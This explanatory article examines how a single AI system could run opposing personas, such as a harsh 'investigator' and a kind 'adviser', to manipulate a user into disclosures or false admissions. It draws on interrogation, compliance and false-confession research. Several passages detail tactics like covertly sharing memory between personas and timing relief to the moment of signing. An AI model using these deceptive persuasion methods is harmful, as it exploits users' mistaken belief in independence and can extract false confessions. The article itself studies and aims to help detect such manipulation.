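# How one AI can use opposing personas to persuade people, and how auditors can detect it

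## What does it mean for one AI to play several opposing roles?

In coordinated multi-persona persuasion, one AI system uses several characters to influence a person who thinks they are independent of one another. The best-known human equivalent is the "good cop, bad cop" routine, in which one officer threatens a suspect and another offers sympathy. The routine takes two officers, but a single large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write both parts. Much of the evidence on how well this would work is indirect and comes from psychologists' research on interrogation and false confessions, and from experiments in which people talk with one chatbot or with several.

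A persona is a character that an AI system speaks as, with its own name, role and manner. The controller is the system or operator that decides what several personas say and what goal they serve. Two personas are under common control when they have the same controller, whether or not the user knows it.

Suppose a shop worker opens her employer's staff app and finds a message about missing stock from an "investigator", who says the losses fall on her shifts and that a report will go to head office at six o'clock unless she accounts for them. A few minutes later, a "staff adviser" starts a second chat, calls the investigator heavy-handed, asks how she is holding up, and offers to help her write an explanation. One AI system is writing both sets of messages, although the two senders seem to her to have only an employer in common. The system's operator wants a signed statement that closes the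 case.

### Three conditions

The case counts as coordinated multi-persona persuasion because one controller uses both the investigator and the adviser to pursue one goal, and the plan relies on her believing that they are independent.

Controlling several accounts is often harmless by itself, and people did it long before chatbots could. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied the comment sections of nine websites, including CNN and Breitbart, and called anyone who controlled two or more accounts a "puppetmaster". They found 3,656 accounts run by puppetmasters. Some puppetmasters pretended to be separate people, while others didn't hide that their accounts were connected.

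The shared goal can be hard to see because the personas may profess conflicting goals. The investigator threatens to report the employee, while the adviser promises to protect her. The controller's goal is the one that matters, and it need not appear in either persona's instructions. An operator could tell the model only to "help the employee write a full account" and have an ordinary program file the result as evidence against her. The arrangement would then serve the operator's purpose even though the text the model receives contains no sign of it.

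Independence matters to people partly because agreement between independent sources is evidence. If three strangers report the same thing, each may have seen it separately. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, point out that this reasoning fails for AI agents (language models given a role and a task). A developer can easily set up several agents on one source of data, so their number has no bearing on whether they are right. People also rely on independence to judge loyalty. The shop worker confides in the adviser because she thinks the adviser and the investigator want different things for her.

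This last condition is the hardest to apply because it concerns what someone believes, and that belief may only partly explain her response. She might become less guarded after a kind word even if she knew that one program wrote both parts. A workable check is to imagine telling her this. If she would then withhold what she was about to type, the plan relied on her mistake. Telling her only that both are AI would not be enough, because two AI systems can have different owners and purposes.

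### How one model runs several personas

A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. Developers put standing instructions, called the "system prompt", before the conversation, and these can give the model a name, a job and a tone. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Agent definitions*, describes the core of an agent as a name, a set of instructions and a choice of model, with tools and other extras added as needed. Two agents can therefore share a model and differ only in a paragraph of text. *Symphony-Coord* (2026), a paper on dividing tasks among agents, gave a single model, DeepSeek-V3, five system prompts, and its routing program treated the results as five candidate agents. For the shop, the investigator's prompt would specify short formal messages and a deadline, and the adviser's would specify warmth and open questions.

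The next piece is a coordinating program, or orchestrator, which decides which persona writes next and what text it receives. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built one to study software teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. Each agent had its own conversation history, and agents could share information only through messages or files in a shared workspace. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two arrangements. In a handoff, a specialist agent takes over the conversation and answers the user directly. In the other, a manager agent keeps control of the reply and calls on specialists in the background. In the shop worker's case, the investigator could pass her to the adviser, or an unseen manager could decide every line that both of them send. Developers also hide handoffs to make conversations run more smoothly, so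 a hidden handoff is weak evidence of manipulation on its own.

Whoever designs the orchestrator also decides whether it can override an agent's decision and whether memory lasts from one round to the next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compares ways of organising agents, lists these among several design choices.

Memory connects the two chats. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) distinguishes private memory, which belongs to one agent, from a common pool that all agents can read and write. It also covers systems that let each agent see only part of the pool, which would suit a deceptive controller. Suppose the shop worker tells the adviser that she once left the stockroom unlocked on a Thursday. The controller can store the remark and add one line to the investigator's next prompt, telling it to ask who had access on Thursday. The investigator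 then asks her a sharper question, and she sees no sign that it came from her chat with the adviser.

Nobody built these systems to deceive anyone. They show that the parts are ordinary and that adding a second persona costs very little, unlike hiring a second interrogator.

Splitting up the work may weaken the safety training that one might expect to stop a model from playing such a part. Srinivasan and colleagues gave single agents and nine-agent teams the same job, writing a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Catching nearly every case conflicted with keeping costs down. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Agents in teams tended to keep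 to their own assignments even when they observed harm that they would have acted on alone. This was software work with no user to persuade, and the gap varied too much between models to give an estimate for the shop. The same mechanism could still apply there, because instructions to be a kind adviser contain nothing obvious for a model to refuse.

### Four forms

The shop worker faces the contrast tactic, which pairs a harsh role with a kind one so that the kind one gains influence. Researchers have tested the pairing in human negotiations, and interrogators have several names for it. Rumsfeld (2003), then US defense secretary, listed it as "Mutt and Jeff" in a memo on interrogation techniques. The harsh interrogator makes the threat and the kind one offers shelter from it, so the suspect may talk out of trust, or out of fear that the harsh one will come back. Two officers at one police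 station openly share an employer, so the suspect is mistaken only in believing that the kind officer's sympathy is real and that this officer might act against the harsh one's wishes.

A staged peer appears to be in the same position as the user. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people chat about healthy eating with an AI persuader. For three quarters of them, a second agent, "Yuu", joined as a fellow target of the persuasion. GPT-4.1 wrote the lines for both agents. Yuu began by raising doubts and counterarguments. In two of the three groups that met Yuu, the experimenters' program replaced Yuu's prompt at the third turn with one that called for agreement, and Yuu started agreeing with the persuader. To build camaraderie, some participants had first spent five turns chatting with Yuu, without the persuader, about their exercise, sleep or cleaning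 habits. Participants knew that Yuu was a dialogue agent, but they could not see the prompt change. In the shop example, the staged peer would be a "colleague" facing the same accusation who objects at first and then decides to sign.

In a chorus, several personas agree with one another, and they either all disagree with the user or all repeat an opinion the user already holds. Song and colleagues had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five agents, keeping the content the same while changing the number of agents. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that a single adversary could operate thousands of AI personas with lasting identities, which pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. This is a forecast about politics, and no experiment supports that number. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus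 as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, call the tactic "consensus theater".

In false opposition, one controller supplies both sides of a dispute, or represents both, and hides that they are coordinated. Lee and Lee describe a version in which a system presents obviously extreme counter-evidence so that the user rejects it and holds the intended belief more firmly, while the exchange looks balanced. They did not test this, but infer the risk from an experiment with 127 people and three agents, in which participants who sensed scripted or coordinated pressure often held firmly to their own views. When one controller represents both sides, the adviser might offer to negotiate with the investigator on the shop worker's behalf, then return with a settlement that the controller had chosen before the talks began.

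People who run several accounts seem to make them support each other more often than argue. Kumar and colleagues found that one account in a pair supported the other in 30% of cases and attacked it in 10%. Accounts that attacked their partners were no more likely than others to pose as separate people, so many of those arguments may have had no deceptive purpose. These findings may not apply to an AI in a private chat with an accused employee, because that setting is very different from a comment section and a human who argues both sides has to do the work of writing both.

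The forms can overlap. The staff adviser plays the kind role in a contrast tactic. If the adviser also offered to negotiate on the shop worker's behalf, that would add false opposition.

### Open uses of several agents

Many systems use several roles without misleading anyone. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) added an AI devil's advocate to the group chats of 48 people, who worked in teams of three "seniors" and one "junior" on decisions such as whom to promote. The AI posted a counterargument after roughly every eight messages. Average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, though people's sense that they could safely speak up did not change significantly. The participants knew that an AI was producing the objections, and an objection is just as useful when the group knows that someone was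 assigned to make it.

Teaching has similar examples. The system in *Dr. AGENTONOMICS* (2026) has four roles, including tutor, lecture writer and design consultant, and an orchestrator that switches between them according to the request. A panel of AI tutors who argue over an essay would be just as innocent if the student knew that one program ran the panel. The tutors would be under common control and have a shared goal, but the student's trust would not depend on a mistake about who was speaking.

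Some commercial uses are harder to classify. For example, a sales chatbot might "ask the manager" about a discount when the manager is another prompt on the same system. The pretence matters little if the customer would have paid the same price anyway, but it is manipulative if the manager's reluctance is what makes the discount feel like a favour. An outsider could not easily tell which had happened with a given customer.

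Lee and Lee propose that chat interfaces show users whether agents share tools, memory or sources. For the shop worker, one sentence above the adviser's chat would be enough: "The same system runs this adviser and the investigator, and both receive what you write here."

### What the shop worker could lose

She could give away private information. The US Army's manual on gathering intelligence from people, *FM 2-22.3* (2006), uses the term "elicitation" for drawing information from someone who does not know the specific purpose of the conversation, as the adviser does here. The shop worker might mention her debts, a medical condition that made her leave early, or a colleague who gives friends a discount. All of this may be true, and she would not have told the investigator any of it. A disclosure is information that a person gives and might otherwise have kept back.

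She could also admit to something she did not do. The adviser suggests she say "I may have forgotten to scan some items" because it will look cooperative. She doesn't remember missing any, but it is ten to six. The Army manual warns human interrogators to avoid leading questions, partly because a frightened source tends to give the answer the questioner seems to want. That warning fits her situation, though it is professional advice and not an experimental finding.

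Or she could make a bad choice in a hurry, such as resigning, agreeing to repay the value of the stock, or giving up a meeting with her union representative. This is compliance, which means doing or agreeing to what someone asks, with or without believing it is right.

A tactic that draws out true secrets may not produce signed false admissions, and vice versa, so each kind of harm needs its own evidence. False admissions can also hurt the employer, because if an employee signs an admission to taking stock she never took, whoever did take it still has access to the stockroom.

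## Why does a harsh partner make a kind one more persuasive?

The shop worker would probably tell the adviser less if the investigator had not written to her first. Psychologists have three explanations. The harsh partner may make an ordinary person seem unusually kind, an effect called perceptual contrast. Sudden relief from fear may briefly leave people confused and easier to persuade. Or the two partners may divide the arguing, with one warning against refusing and the other making agreement look safe.

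In most of the experiments behind these explanations, people bargained with a team or answered a stranger's small request. None used AI personas or took place in a police interrogation. They can suggest how the contrast tactic might work on the shop worker, but they are much weaker evidence of how effective it would be.

### Perceptual contrast

People judge many things against whatever came just before, so a civil clerk seems charming after a rude one. *Emotional Contrast Strategies as Means of Social Influence* (Rafaeli and Sutton, 1991) applied this idea to criminal interrogators and bill collectors, whose jobs consist largely of getting things from reluctant people. The study was qualitative, so it describes how practitioners combine displays of anger and warmth but cannot show how much a suspect or debtor would have given up without the combination.

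*The Good Cop, Bad Cop Negotiation Strategy*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, quotes Sutton's later summary that the contrast makes the kind partner's "carrots" seem sweeter and the harsh partner's "sticks" seem harsher. If that is right, the adviser would need only ordinary politeness, because the shop worker has just been reading the investigator's harsh messages.

Brodt and Tuchinsky (2000) tested the tactic experimentally in *Working Together but in Opposition*. According to Harvard's Program on Negotiation, they found that it can win a negotiator a much better deal, but only if the harsh partner goes first.

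This is consistent with perceptual contrast, but other explanations fit too. Putting the kind partner second also ends the meeting on a friendly note and relieves any tension the harsh partner caused.

In a newer laboratory experiment, *The Good-Cop and Bad-Cop Negotiation Approach* (2020), teams bargained over a deal in which both sides could gain by trading wisely. The team that used the tactic took the larger share of the value. The total value was also greater, so giving in to a kind partner isn't always a mistake. Giving in is harder to justify for the shop worker, because if she took nothing, signing creates no extra value for her to share.

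### Relief after fear

Dolinski and Nawrat (1998), in *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance*, studied the effect behind the good-cop/bad-cop interrogation routine without using interrogators. They suspected that the routine works because fear is followed by relief, and that any fright would make people more compliant if its cause suddenly disappeared.

In one experiment, researchers put papers that looked like parking fines under the windscreen wipers of illegally parked cars. When the drivers picked them up, they found an advertisement for a hair product or an appeal for blood donors. Other drivers found the same papers taped to the car door, where the police never leave fines, and a third group found no paper. A student then asked each driver to fill in a survey about traffic. Of the 100 drivers who had been scared, 62 agreed, compared with 37 of the 100 who found the paper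 on the door and 18 of the 50 who found no paper.

Dolinski (2011), in *Two for the seesaw*, a review of this research, describes an experiment that separated the effect of fear from the effect of relief. The researchers told some school students to expect mild electric shocks for mistakes in a learning task. A few minutes later, they told half of these students that they would be throwing darts instead. While the students waited, a young woman with no apparent link to the study asked them to help an orphanage. The relieved students agreed most often, and those who still expected shocks agreed less often than students who had not been frightened.

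A good mood doesn't seem to explain the result either. In another version of the parking experiment, drivers who received real fines complied less than drivers who had only a false alarm. The relieved drivers reported no more positive emotion than the others.

Dolinski proposes that each emotion prepares the body and mind for a particular kind of action, as fear prepares a person to freeze or run. When the threat vanishes, that preparation is useless, but nothing has replaced it yet. For a short time the person falls back on habits, and one of the most common is saying yes to a polite request.

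The best evidence for this comes from a street collection. Experimenters blew a whistle at jaywalkers, who looked round, saw no police officer and carried on. A collector then asked them for money, giving either no reason, an empty reason (the collectors had to raise as much as possible) or a real one (the money would pay for a holiday camp for disabled people).

| What the collector offered | Gave without asking anything: no whistle | Gave without asking anything: after whistle | Asked for more information: no whistle | Asked for more information: after whistle |
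|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 11% | 39% | 49% | 20% |
| Empty reason | 15% | 76% | 57% | 8% |
| Real reason | 59% | 72% | – | – |

With a bare request, about 60% of people in both groups either gave at once or asked a question, so the whistle seems to have turned people who would have asked questions into people who gave without asking. With an empty reason, the whistle did this and also raised the combined share from 72% to 84%. The loss of questions may matter more to the shop worker than the money does, because asking who the adviser works for would protect her.

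However, the effect is easily disrupted. Dolinski describes an experiment in which an apparently blind man grabbed shoppers by the shoulder as they left a shopping centre, then apologised. Of these shoppers, 53% agreed to a five-minute questionnaire, compared with 30% of people who had not met him. In another group, the man also asked how long it was until a certain hour, so people had to look at their watches and do a small sum, and only 30% agreed. A delay can also remove the effect. In a laboratory experiment by Spiewak (2002), about two minutes passed between the relief and the request, and the technique did not work.

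#### A replication, and a problem for relief

Much of this research comes from Dolinski and his collaborators in Poland, so a test by another team is valuable. *Mindlessly Polite* (Kaczmarek and Steffens, 2017) reports two small experiments in Germany. Participants took either an easy or a hard quiz, expecting money for right answers. For some, the computer then reversed the rule, paying 50 cents for each wrong answer and nothing for a right one. People who had done well lost the money they expected, while people who had done badly were pleasantly surprised. As participants left, a student asked them to sign a pointless petition for the right to choose how to travel to the university.

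In the first experiment, 28 of the 40 people who had been through a reversal signed, compared with 17 of the 39 who had not. In the second, the figures were 10 of 19 and 4 of 21. This second difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

The direction of the reversal made no significant difference. In the first experiment, 67% signed after bad news turned good, and 74% signed after good news turned bad. Nawrat and Dolinski (2007), in *"Seesaw of emotions" and compliance*, had already found that cancelling good news could raise compliance, though usually by less than cancelling bad news. Disappointed people are not relieved, so relief cannot be the whole explanation. Kaczmarek and Steffens suggest that surprise takes up people's attention. Dolinski, Dolinska and Bar-Tal (2017), in *Cognitive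 Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework*, propose instead that a rapid change of emotion leaves people uncertain, and that agreeing to a request helps them cope with the uncertainty.

In Brodt and Tuchinsky's research, a kind partner followed by a harsh one did not succeed, so not every sharp reversal works equally well. The difference between this result and the German experiments may lie in who made the request. In the German experiments, a neutral student asked for the signature after both emotions had passed, whereas in the negotiation, reversing the order meant that the harsh partner spoke last. If so, an operator running both personas would do better to have the kind one make the request.

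#### How well this fits the routine

The comparison with "good cop, bad cop" has a further weakness. The whistle was a false alarm and the paper was not a fine, so the danger had completely passed before anyone asked for anything, but a suspect still has the harsh officer in the next room. The shop worker can talk to the adviser, but the report still goes to head office at six o'clock. She is therefore somewhere between the students who escaped the shocks and those who still expected them, who were the least willing to help.

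Timing is also a problem, because the confusion fades within about two minutes. The adviser first writes a few minutes after the investigator, and drafting a statement takes longer than agreeing to a survey, so the confusion could hardly last until she finished. A controller could get round this by delaying the relief until the statement is ready to sign. The adviser would then present the statement in the same message that tells her head office has dropped its plan to call the police. An AI system could time this to the second, though none of these experiments tested such a sequence.

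The kind partner's argument also seems to matter. Dolinski notes that a kind interrogator is pleasant but also typically tells the suspect that confessing is the only chance left. He and Szczucka tested whether adding an argument makes a request more persuasive. In a railway station, a woman asked passers-by whether they had dropped a wallet, then tried to sell them charity cards after they had checked their pockets. About 24% bought some. When she added one sentence about how noble it is to help the helpless, 39% did. Among people who had not been asked about a wallet, about 9% bought cards, and the added sentence made no difference.

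### Specialised arguments

Brodt and Tuchinsky explain the tactic mainly through what each partner argues. They use a model that Brodt had developed with Duncan, in which the target weighs accepting a proposal against rejecting it. Either choice can turn out well or badly. The target accepts when

pa·U(A,G) + (1−pa)·U(A,B) > pr·U(R,G) + (1−pr)·U(R,B)

A means accepting, R rejecting, G a good outcome and B a bad one. U is how much the target values each combination of choice and outcome. The target thinks the probability of a good outcome is pa after accepting and pr after rejecting. Each side of the inequality is the average value of the good and bad outcomes, weighted by these probabilities.

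The harsh partner lowers pr by making refusal look dangerous, while the kind partner raises pa by making acceptance look safe. Neither partner has to change what the target wants.

Invented numbers can show how the two roles combine. Suppose the shop worker values being cleared without signing anything at 100, and losing her job without signing at 20. Signing and keeping her job is worth 70 to her, because the admission stays on file, and signing but losing her job anyway is worth 0. Before either persona writes, she thinks she has a 60% chance of being cleared if she refuses to sign, and a 50% chance of keeping her job if she signs.

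| Who has written to her | pa | pr | Value of signing | Value of refusing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | .5 | .6 | 35 | 68 | Refuse |
| Investigator only | .5 | .2 | 35 | 36 | Refuse, narrowly |
| Adviser only | .8 | .6 | 56 | 68 | Refuse |
| Both | .8 | .2 | 56 | 36 | Sign |

With the investigator alone, for instance, refusing is worth .2 × 100 + .8 × 20 = 36, while signing is still worth .5 × 70 = 35. Only the two personas together can get the signature.

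If this account is right, two partners who play the same role should usually be less persuasive than a mixed pair. Once the target believes a warning, a second partner adds little by repeating it, but a different kind of argument gives the target something new to consider.

In principle, a strong enough threat would work without any kindness. If the investigator pushed pr down to .1, refusing would be worth only 28 and the shop worker would sign even without an adviser. The kind partner lets the operator get the same result with a milder threat, which is easier to defend if anyone later reads the messages.

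The inequality does not account for order, though. Lowering pr and then raising pa gives the same total as the reverse order, so the model alone cannot explain why the tactic works only when the harsh partner goes first. The arguments may depend on each other. For example, an adviser's offer to keep the matter away from head office has no value until someone has threatened to send it there. A harsh partner who speaks last may also undo the kind one's reassurances, which would lower pa as well as pr. Perceptual contrast could add to either effect.

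The model also suggests why common control matters so much. The shop worker bases her estimate of pa on the adviser's word. If she learned that whoever controls the investigator also writes the adviser's messages, she would have good reason to return pa to .5. At that value she refuses, even if she fears the investigator as much as before.

### Does the tactic need two speakers?

The harsh-and-kind tactic probably doesn't require two people. *Black-Hat/White-Hat Strategy in Bilateral Negotiation* (Hilty and Carnevale, 1993) found similar results when one negotiator played both roles. Harvard's Program on Negotiation lists four variants that Rafaeli and Sutton identified, two of which need only one person in the room. In one, a lone negotiator switches between friendliness and impatience. In the other, a friendly negotiator warns that the boss will offer a worse deal tomorrow. The remaining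 two variants use a pair, who either take turns with the target or argue in front of the target.

In the fear-then-relief experiments, a piece of paper was enough to replace the harsh partner, so an ordinary chatbot with one name could use much of the tactic. For example, the staff adviser might tell the shop worker that "the system" will escalate the case automatically at six. That warning would have the effect of a harsh partner, even though no second persona sent a message.

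A second persona may still be useful because it makes the kind role easier to believe. A single persona that threatens and then comforts has to explain the change, and the target may remember the threat. The adviser has never threatened anyone and can even agree that the investigator is being unfair, which gives the shop worker a reason to think the two want different things.

Researchers could directly test how much a second persona adds by having one group talk with a harsh persona and a kind one, and another group with a single persona that sends the same messages in the same order. Any difference in how persuaded the groups are would come from the appearance of a second speaker.

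People who face a harsh negotiator and a kind one may struggle to tell whether they are seeing a tactic, because an honest disagreement can look the same. Harvard's Program on Negotiation suggests naming the tactic aloud, but warns that this can cause offence if the two negotiators simply have different personalities and concerns.

### From bargaining to interrogation

It is unclear how often police use the routine. It is common in crime films, and Rumsfeld's memo shows that officials considered it for military prisoners, but neither shows how often police use it. For *Inside the Interrogation Room*, Leo (1996) spent more than 500 hours in the detective division of one large city police department, where he observed 122 interrogations and viewed another 60 on video. Any frequencies from that work describe a single American department in the 1990s, and a tactic can be common without being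 effective. The study also gives some indication of how exposed suspects are to detectives' tactics, since 78% gave up their right to end the questioning after hearing a formal warning, which the shop worker does not get.

The historical evidence that the routine makes prisoners talk is weak as well. Dolinski cites the Polish writer Herling-Grudziński, who described Soviet interrogators torturing a prisoner before a considerate colleague offered him a comfortable seat and a cigarette. In his account, prisoners who had refused to confess would then testify against themselves and their friends. Even if the account is accurate, we can't tell how much the kindness contributed, because the prisoners had also been tortured.

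A sceptic would also point out that a survey takes ten minutes to fill in, while a confession can lead to years in prison. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, asked people queuing at a photocopier to let someone go ahead. An empty reason worked as well as a real one when that person had five pages to copy, but not when they had twenty. People seem to think more carefully when more is at stake, which should protect a suspect with a great deal to lose.

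Dolinski accepts that account for routine situations but not for sudden relief. He argues that relieved people lack the mental capacity to think carefully at that moment, even when the stakes are high. In one of his team's experiments, relieved participants took longer to spot a face with a different expression, and in another they solved fewer arithmetic problems. He also points out that drivers often make silly mistakes just after a dangerous moment, when they have every reason to concentrate. He and Odachowska later found the same pattern in driving simulators, where people who had just avoided one collision often made a simple error that caused another. This evidence is a fair answer to the argument about motivation, but it gives less support to the claim about confessions, because an error in the seconds after a near miss is very different from a decision that a suspect can reconsider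 for hours.

Sambrano, Masip and Blandón-Gitlin (2021) note in *How emotions affect judgement and decision making in an interrogation scenario* that little research exists on emotion in forensic settings. Their experiment used a hypothetical interrogation, which is closer to a suspect's situation than a parking fine is, but participants were in no real danger.

Some writers have applied the street experiments to interrogation. An infographic by the American think tank Third Way describes "good cop, bad cop" as a fear-then-relief situation that can create a cognitive deficit. It says interrogators should therefore be wary, since someone who cannot think clearly is a poor source of information. Kaczmarek and Steffens's results give this some support. In their first experiment, people took a nine-question memory test about the petition and the student who presented it, scored as right answers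 minus wrong ones. Those who had been through a reversal averaged 3.98, compared with 5.82 for the others.

Whether poor memory matters depends on what the operator wants. An employer trying to find missing stock needs the shop worker to remember who had the keys on Thursday, so confusing her would be counterproductive. An operator who only wants her signature to close the case doesn't need her to remember anything, and may even prefer that she not read the statement closely.

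None of these experiments measured whether an admission was true, since agreeing to fill in a survey or accepting an offer in a negotiation is not an admission. Brodt and Duncan's inequality has no term for guilt, which can affect the result only through the target's estimates. An innocent shop worker may start with a high pr because she expects the stock records to clear her, so the investigator has to lower it further. But if he claims that the records already point to her, pr falls, and the same calculation that leads a guilty employee to sign will lead her to sign too. Only research on confessions can show how often real pressure produces false confessions as well as true ones.

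## Do pressure tactics produce true confessions or false ones?

Pressure tactics produce both, and in laboratory experiments they raise the rate of false confessions more clearly than the rate of true ones. All of this evidence comes from human questioners rather than chatbots, and most of them were researchers interviewing students. It is still relevant to the shop worker, because the investigator and the adviser each use one of two sets of tactics that a single police interrogator often combines.

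Kassin and McNall (1991), in *Police Interrogations and Confessions*, called these sets of tactics maximization and minimization. An interrogator who maximizes makes the offence, the evidence or the consequences seem worse, for instance by rejecting every denial or inventing evidence. One who minimizes offers sympathy, excuses or hints of leniency, so that the consequences of confessing seem milder. Both belong to accusatorial interrogation, which presumes guilt and aims at a confession. An information-gathering interviewer presumes nothing about guilt and tries to get a full account that someone can check.

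The Reid technique is the most influential accusatorial method in the United States. As Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) explain in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a review of the research, the interrogator begins by stating the suspect's guilt as a fact and dismissing denials. The interrogator also shows sympathy by offering "themes" that excuse the crime. For a workplace theft, the suggested theme is that the employer is to blame for paying so little. The interrogator then asks an "alternative question", which offers a shameful version of the crime and a forgivable one, but no option of innocence. An adviser following this script might tell the shop worker that nobody could live on her wages, then ask whether she sold the stock or just forgot to scan it, so that either answer makes her responsible for the loss.

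Kassin and colleagues describe maximization and minimization as meant to make denial more stressful and confession less so. The two tactics therefore serve much the same purpose as the harsh and kind partners in Brodt and Tuchinsky's account of negotiation.

Presuming guilt makes matters worse for innocent people, because the interrogator treats their denials as resistance. In a 2003 experiment by Kassin and others, participants who expected a suspect to be guilty asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession. The suspects then sounded defensive, and people who listened to the tapes tended to judge them guilty even when they were innocent. The shop's AI system could have the same bias even without a detective's suspicion, because its operator wants a signed statement and the prompts may frame every denial as an obstacle.

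### Why an innocent person might sign

Maximization can make denial look hopeless. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found that his parents had been attacked. After hours of accusations and denials, a detective told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker, when in fact his father was still in a coma. Tankleff broke down and confessed, and was not exonerated until 18 years later.

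Minimization is harder to recognise as pressure, because the interrogator need not promise anything. Kassin and McNall had people read one of three versions of a murder interrogation and estimate the suspect's sentence. The detective promised leniency in one version, blamed the victim in another and did neither in the third. People who read the version that blamed the victim expected a lighter sentence than those who read the version with neither tactic, much as people who read the explicit promise did.

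Luke and Alceste (2020) found the same effect in experiments summarised in *Minimization techniques can maximize the chance of a coerced confession*. Moral excuses lowered the sentence people expected by about a third of a standard deviation, partly by making the crime seem less serious. Appeals to honesty led readers to expect leniency in return for a confession. Warnings that the suspect should expect no leniency corrected readers' expectations after a direct promise, but not after minimization. Including "I can't promise anything" in the adviser's chat might therefore do little to protect the shop worker.

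An experiment in *Selling Confession* (Davis, Leo and Follette, 2010) is closer to her situation because it involved a deadline. It tested the "sympathetic detective with a time-limited offer". People who read a transcript containing this tactic thought the detective meant the suspect well and had more power over the charges, and they thought confessing was wiser. Asked what the suspect should do, 74.4% recommended confession for a guilty suspect and 16.7% for an innocent one. A false confession seemed wiser to readers when they thought the evidence was strong and the detective was both kind and powerful. The shop's two personas could encourage these beliefs separately, with the investigator vouching for the evidence and the adviser for the goodwill.

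The people in these studies only read transcripts and had nothing to lose, so the results show how people interpret sympathy but not how many would sign a confession. The results do suggest that an innocent person can decide to confess through ordinary reasoning about consequences.

Being innocent can also make a person less cautious. In a mock-crime experiment by Kassin and Norwick (2004), 81% of innocent participants gave up their right to silence, compared with 36% of guilty ones, and most of the innocent explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. Perillo and Kassin (2011) tested a bluff, in which the questioner mentions evidence that nobody has examined yet. Innocent people were more likely to admit to crashing a computer when they heard that it had recorded their keystrokes, apparently because they expected the recording to clear them later and so felt safer signing.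 Likewise, if the shop worker thinks the stock records will clear her next week, she may sign at ten to six to end the argument rather than hold out.

### Giving in and coming to believe it

Kassin and Wrightsman (1985) divided false confessions into voluntary, compliant and internalized ones. Voluntary confessors come forward without police pressure, many of them to protect the real offender. About 200 people confessed voluntarily after the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932. Pressure tactics matter for compliant and internalized confessions.

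A compliant confessor knows the confession is false but gives it to escape the situation or gain something. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations, each expecting to go home. They retracted almost at once, but juries convicted them, and they were not exonerated until 2002. The shop worker's confession would be compliant if she signed only to keep the report from going to head office.

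In an internalized false confession, an innocent suspect comes to believe the accusation, at least for a while. Peter Reilly, who was innocent, was 18 when he found his mother's body in 1973. Interrogators told him he had failed a lie-detector test that they called infallible. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it," and eventually he described a vivid memory of cutting her throat. In Nebraska, four of the six people wrongly convicted in the "Beatrice Six" murder case confessed after hearing that evidence implicated them and after a police psychologist suggested they had repressed their memories. DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later, yet two of them still had vivid "memories" of the murder.

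Researchers have produced a milder form of this in the laboratory. For *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) asked 79 students to type letters or numbers read aloud to them, and told them to avoid the ALT key because it would crash the computer. The computer crashed anyway, and the experimenter falsely accused them of pressing the key. When a supposed witness said she had seen it happen, 94% signed a confession, compared with 48% when she said she had not. Students who had typed quickly and heard the false witness were more likely than those who had typed slowly and heard no such claim to believe they had done it and to invent details.

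People can easily be unsure whether a finger brushed a key, but they are less likely to be unsure whether they broke a lamp. When Cole and others accused 55 students of breaking one, nobody confessed, even after a false eyewitness claimed to have seen it. So the wording of the shop's accusation matters. The worker would know whether she had carried a box of stock out to her car, but she can't remember every item she scanned. An adviser who replaces "theft" with "forgetting to scan" makes the admission less shameful and also changes it to something she can't rule out having done.

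The kind role may be especially important for internalized confessions. In *False Confessions*, Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski (2024) argue that such confessions have been shown to occur only when suspects distrust their own memory and wrongly believe that the questioner is helping them. They reject the label "coerced" because the suspect doesn't feel coerced. Kassin and colleagues put more weight on false evidence, but both explanations can apply to the same case. The investigator could make the shop worker doubt her memory while the adviser helps her work out what "must have" happened.

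Police have sometimes used someone playing a role to help get a confession. In *Leyra v. Denno*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1954, Camilo Leyra complained of sinus pain while detectives were questioning him about his parents' murder. They brought in a psychiatrist skilled in hypnosis, who posed as a physician there to relieve the pain and drew out a confession. In Israel, detectives told the murder suspect Roman Zadorov that they had found the victim's blood on his toolbox and clothing. That night he asked his cellmate, who was an undercover detective, whether police could make up evidence, and the cellmate assured him that they would not. Zadorov confessed, and a court has since overturned his conviction.

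Like the shop worker, both men confided in someone without knowing who that person really worked for. Both were also under long and heavy questioning, so neither case can show how much the hidden ally added. The ruling in Leyra's favour was about coercion and did not settle whether his confession was true.

### A staged offence

Researchers can seldom tell from real cases how many suspects a tactic pushes into confessing falsely, because nobody knows for certain who was guilty. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*. They recruited 330 students for what was supposedly a study of problem-solving. Each worked with another "student", actually an assistant to the researchers, on some problems they had to solve together and others they had to solve alone. In half the sessions, the assistant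 asked for help with a solo problem. Students who gave her an answer had broken the rule and were guilty. In the other half she didn't ask, so the students were innocent.

An experimenter who did not know which students were guilty then came back and accused each student of sharing an answer. He said the professor in charge was upset, might treat the matter as cheating, and wanted a signed admission. If a student refused, the experimenter repeated his script up to three more times.

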